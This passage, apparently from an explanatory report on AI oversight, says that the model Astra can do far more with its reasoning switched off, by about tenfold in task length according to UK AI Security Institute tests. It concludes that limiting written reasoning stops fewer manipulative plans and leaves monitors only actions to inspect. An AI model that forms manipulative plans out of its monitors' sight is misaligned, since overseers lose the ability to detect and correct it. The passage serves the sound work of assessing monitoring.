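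This advantage is shrinking. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. As models can do more without written reasoning, limiting that reasoning will prevent fewer manipulative plans, and a monitor will have only the model's actions to examine.
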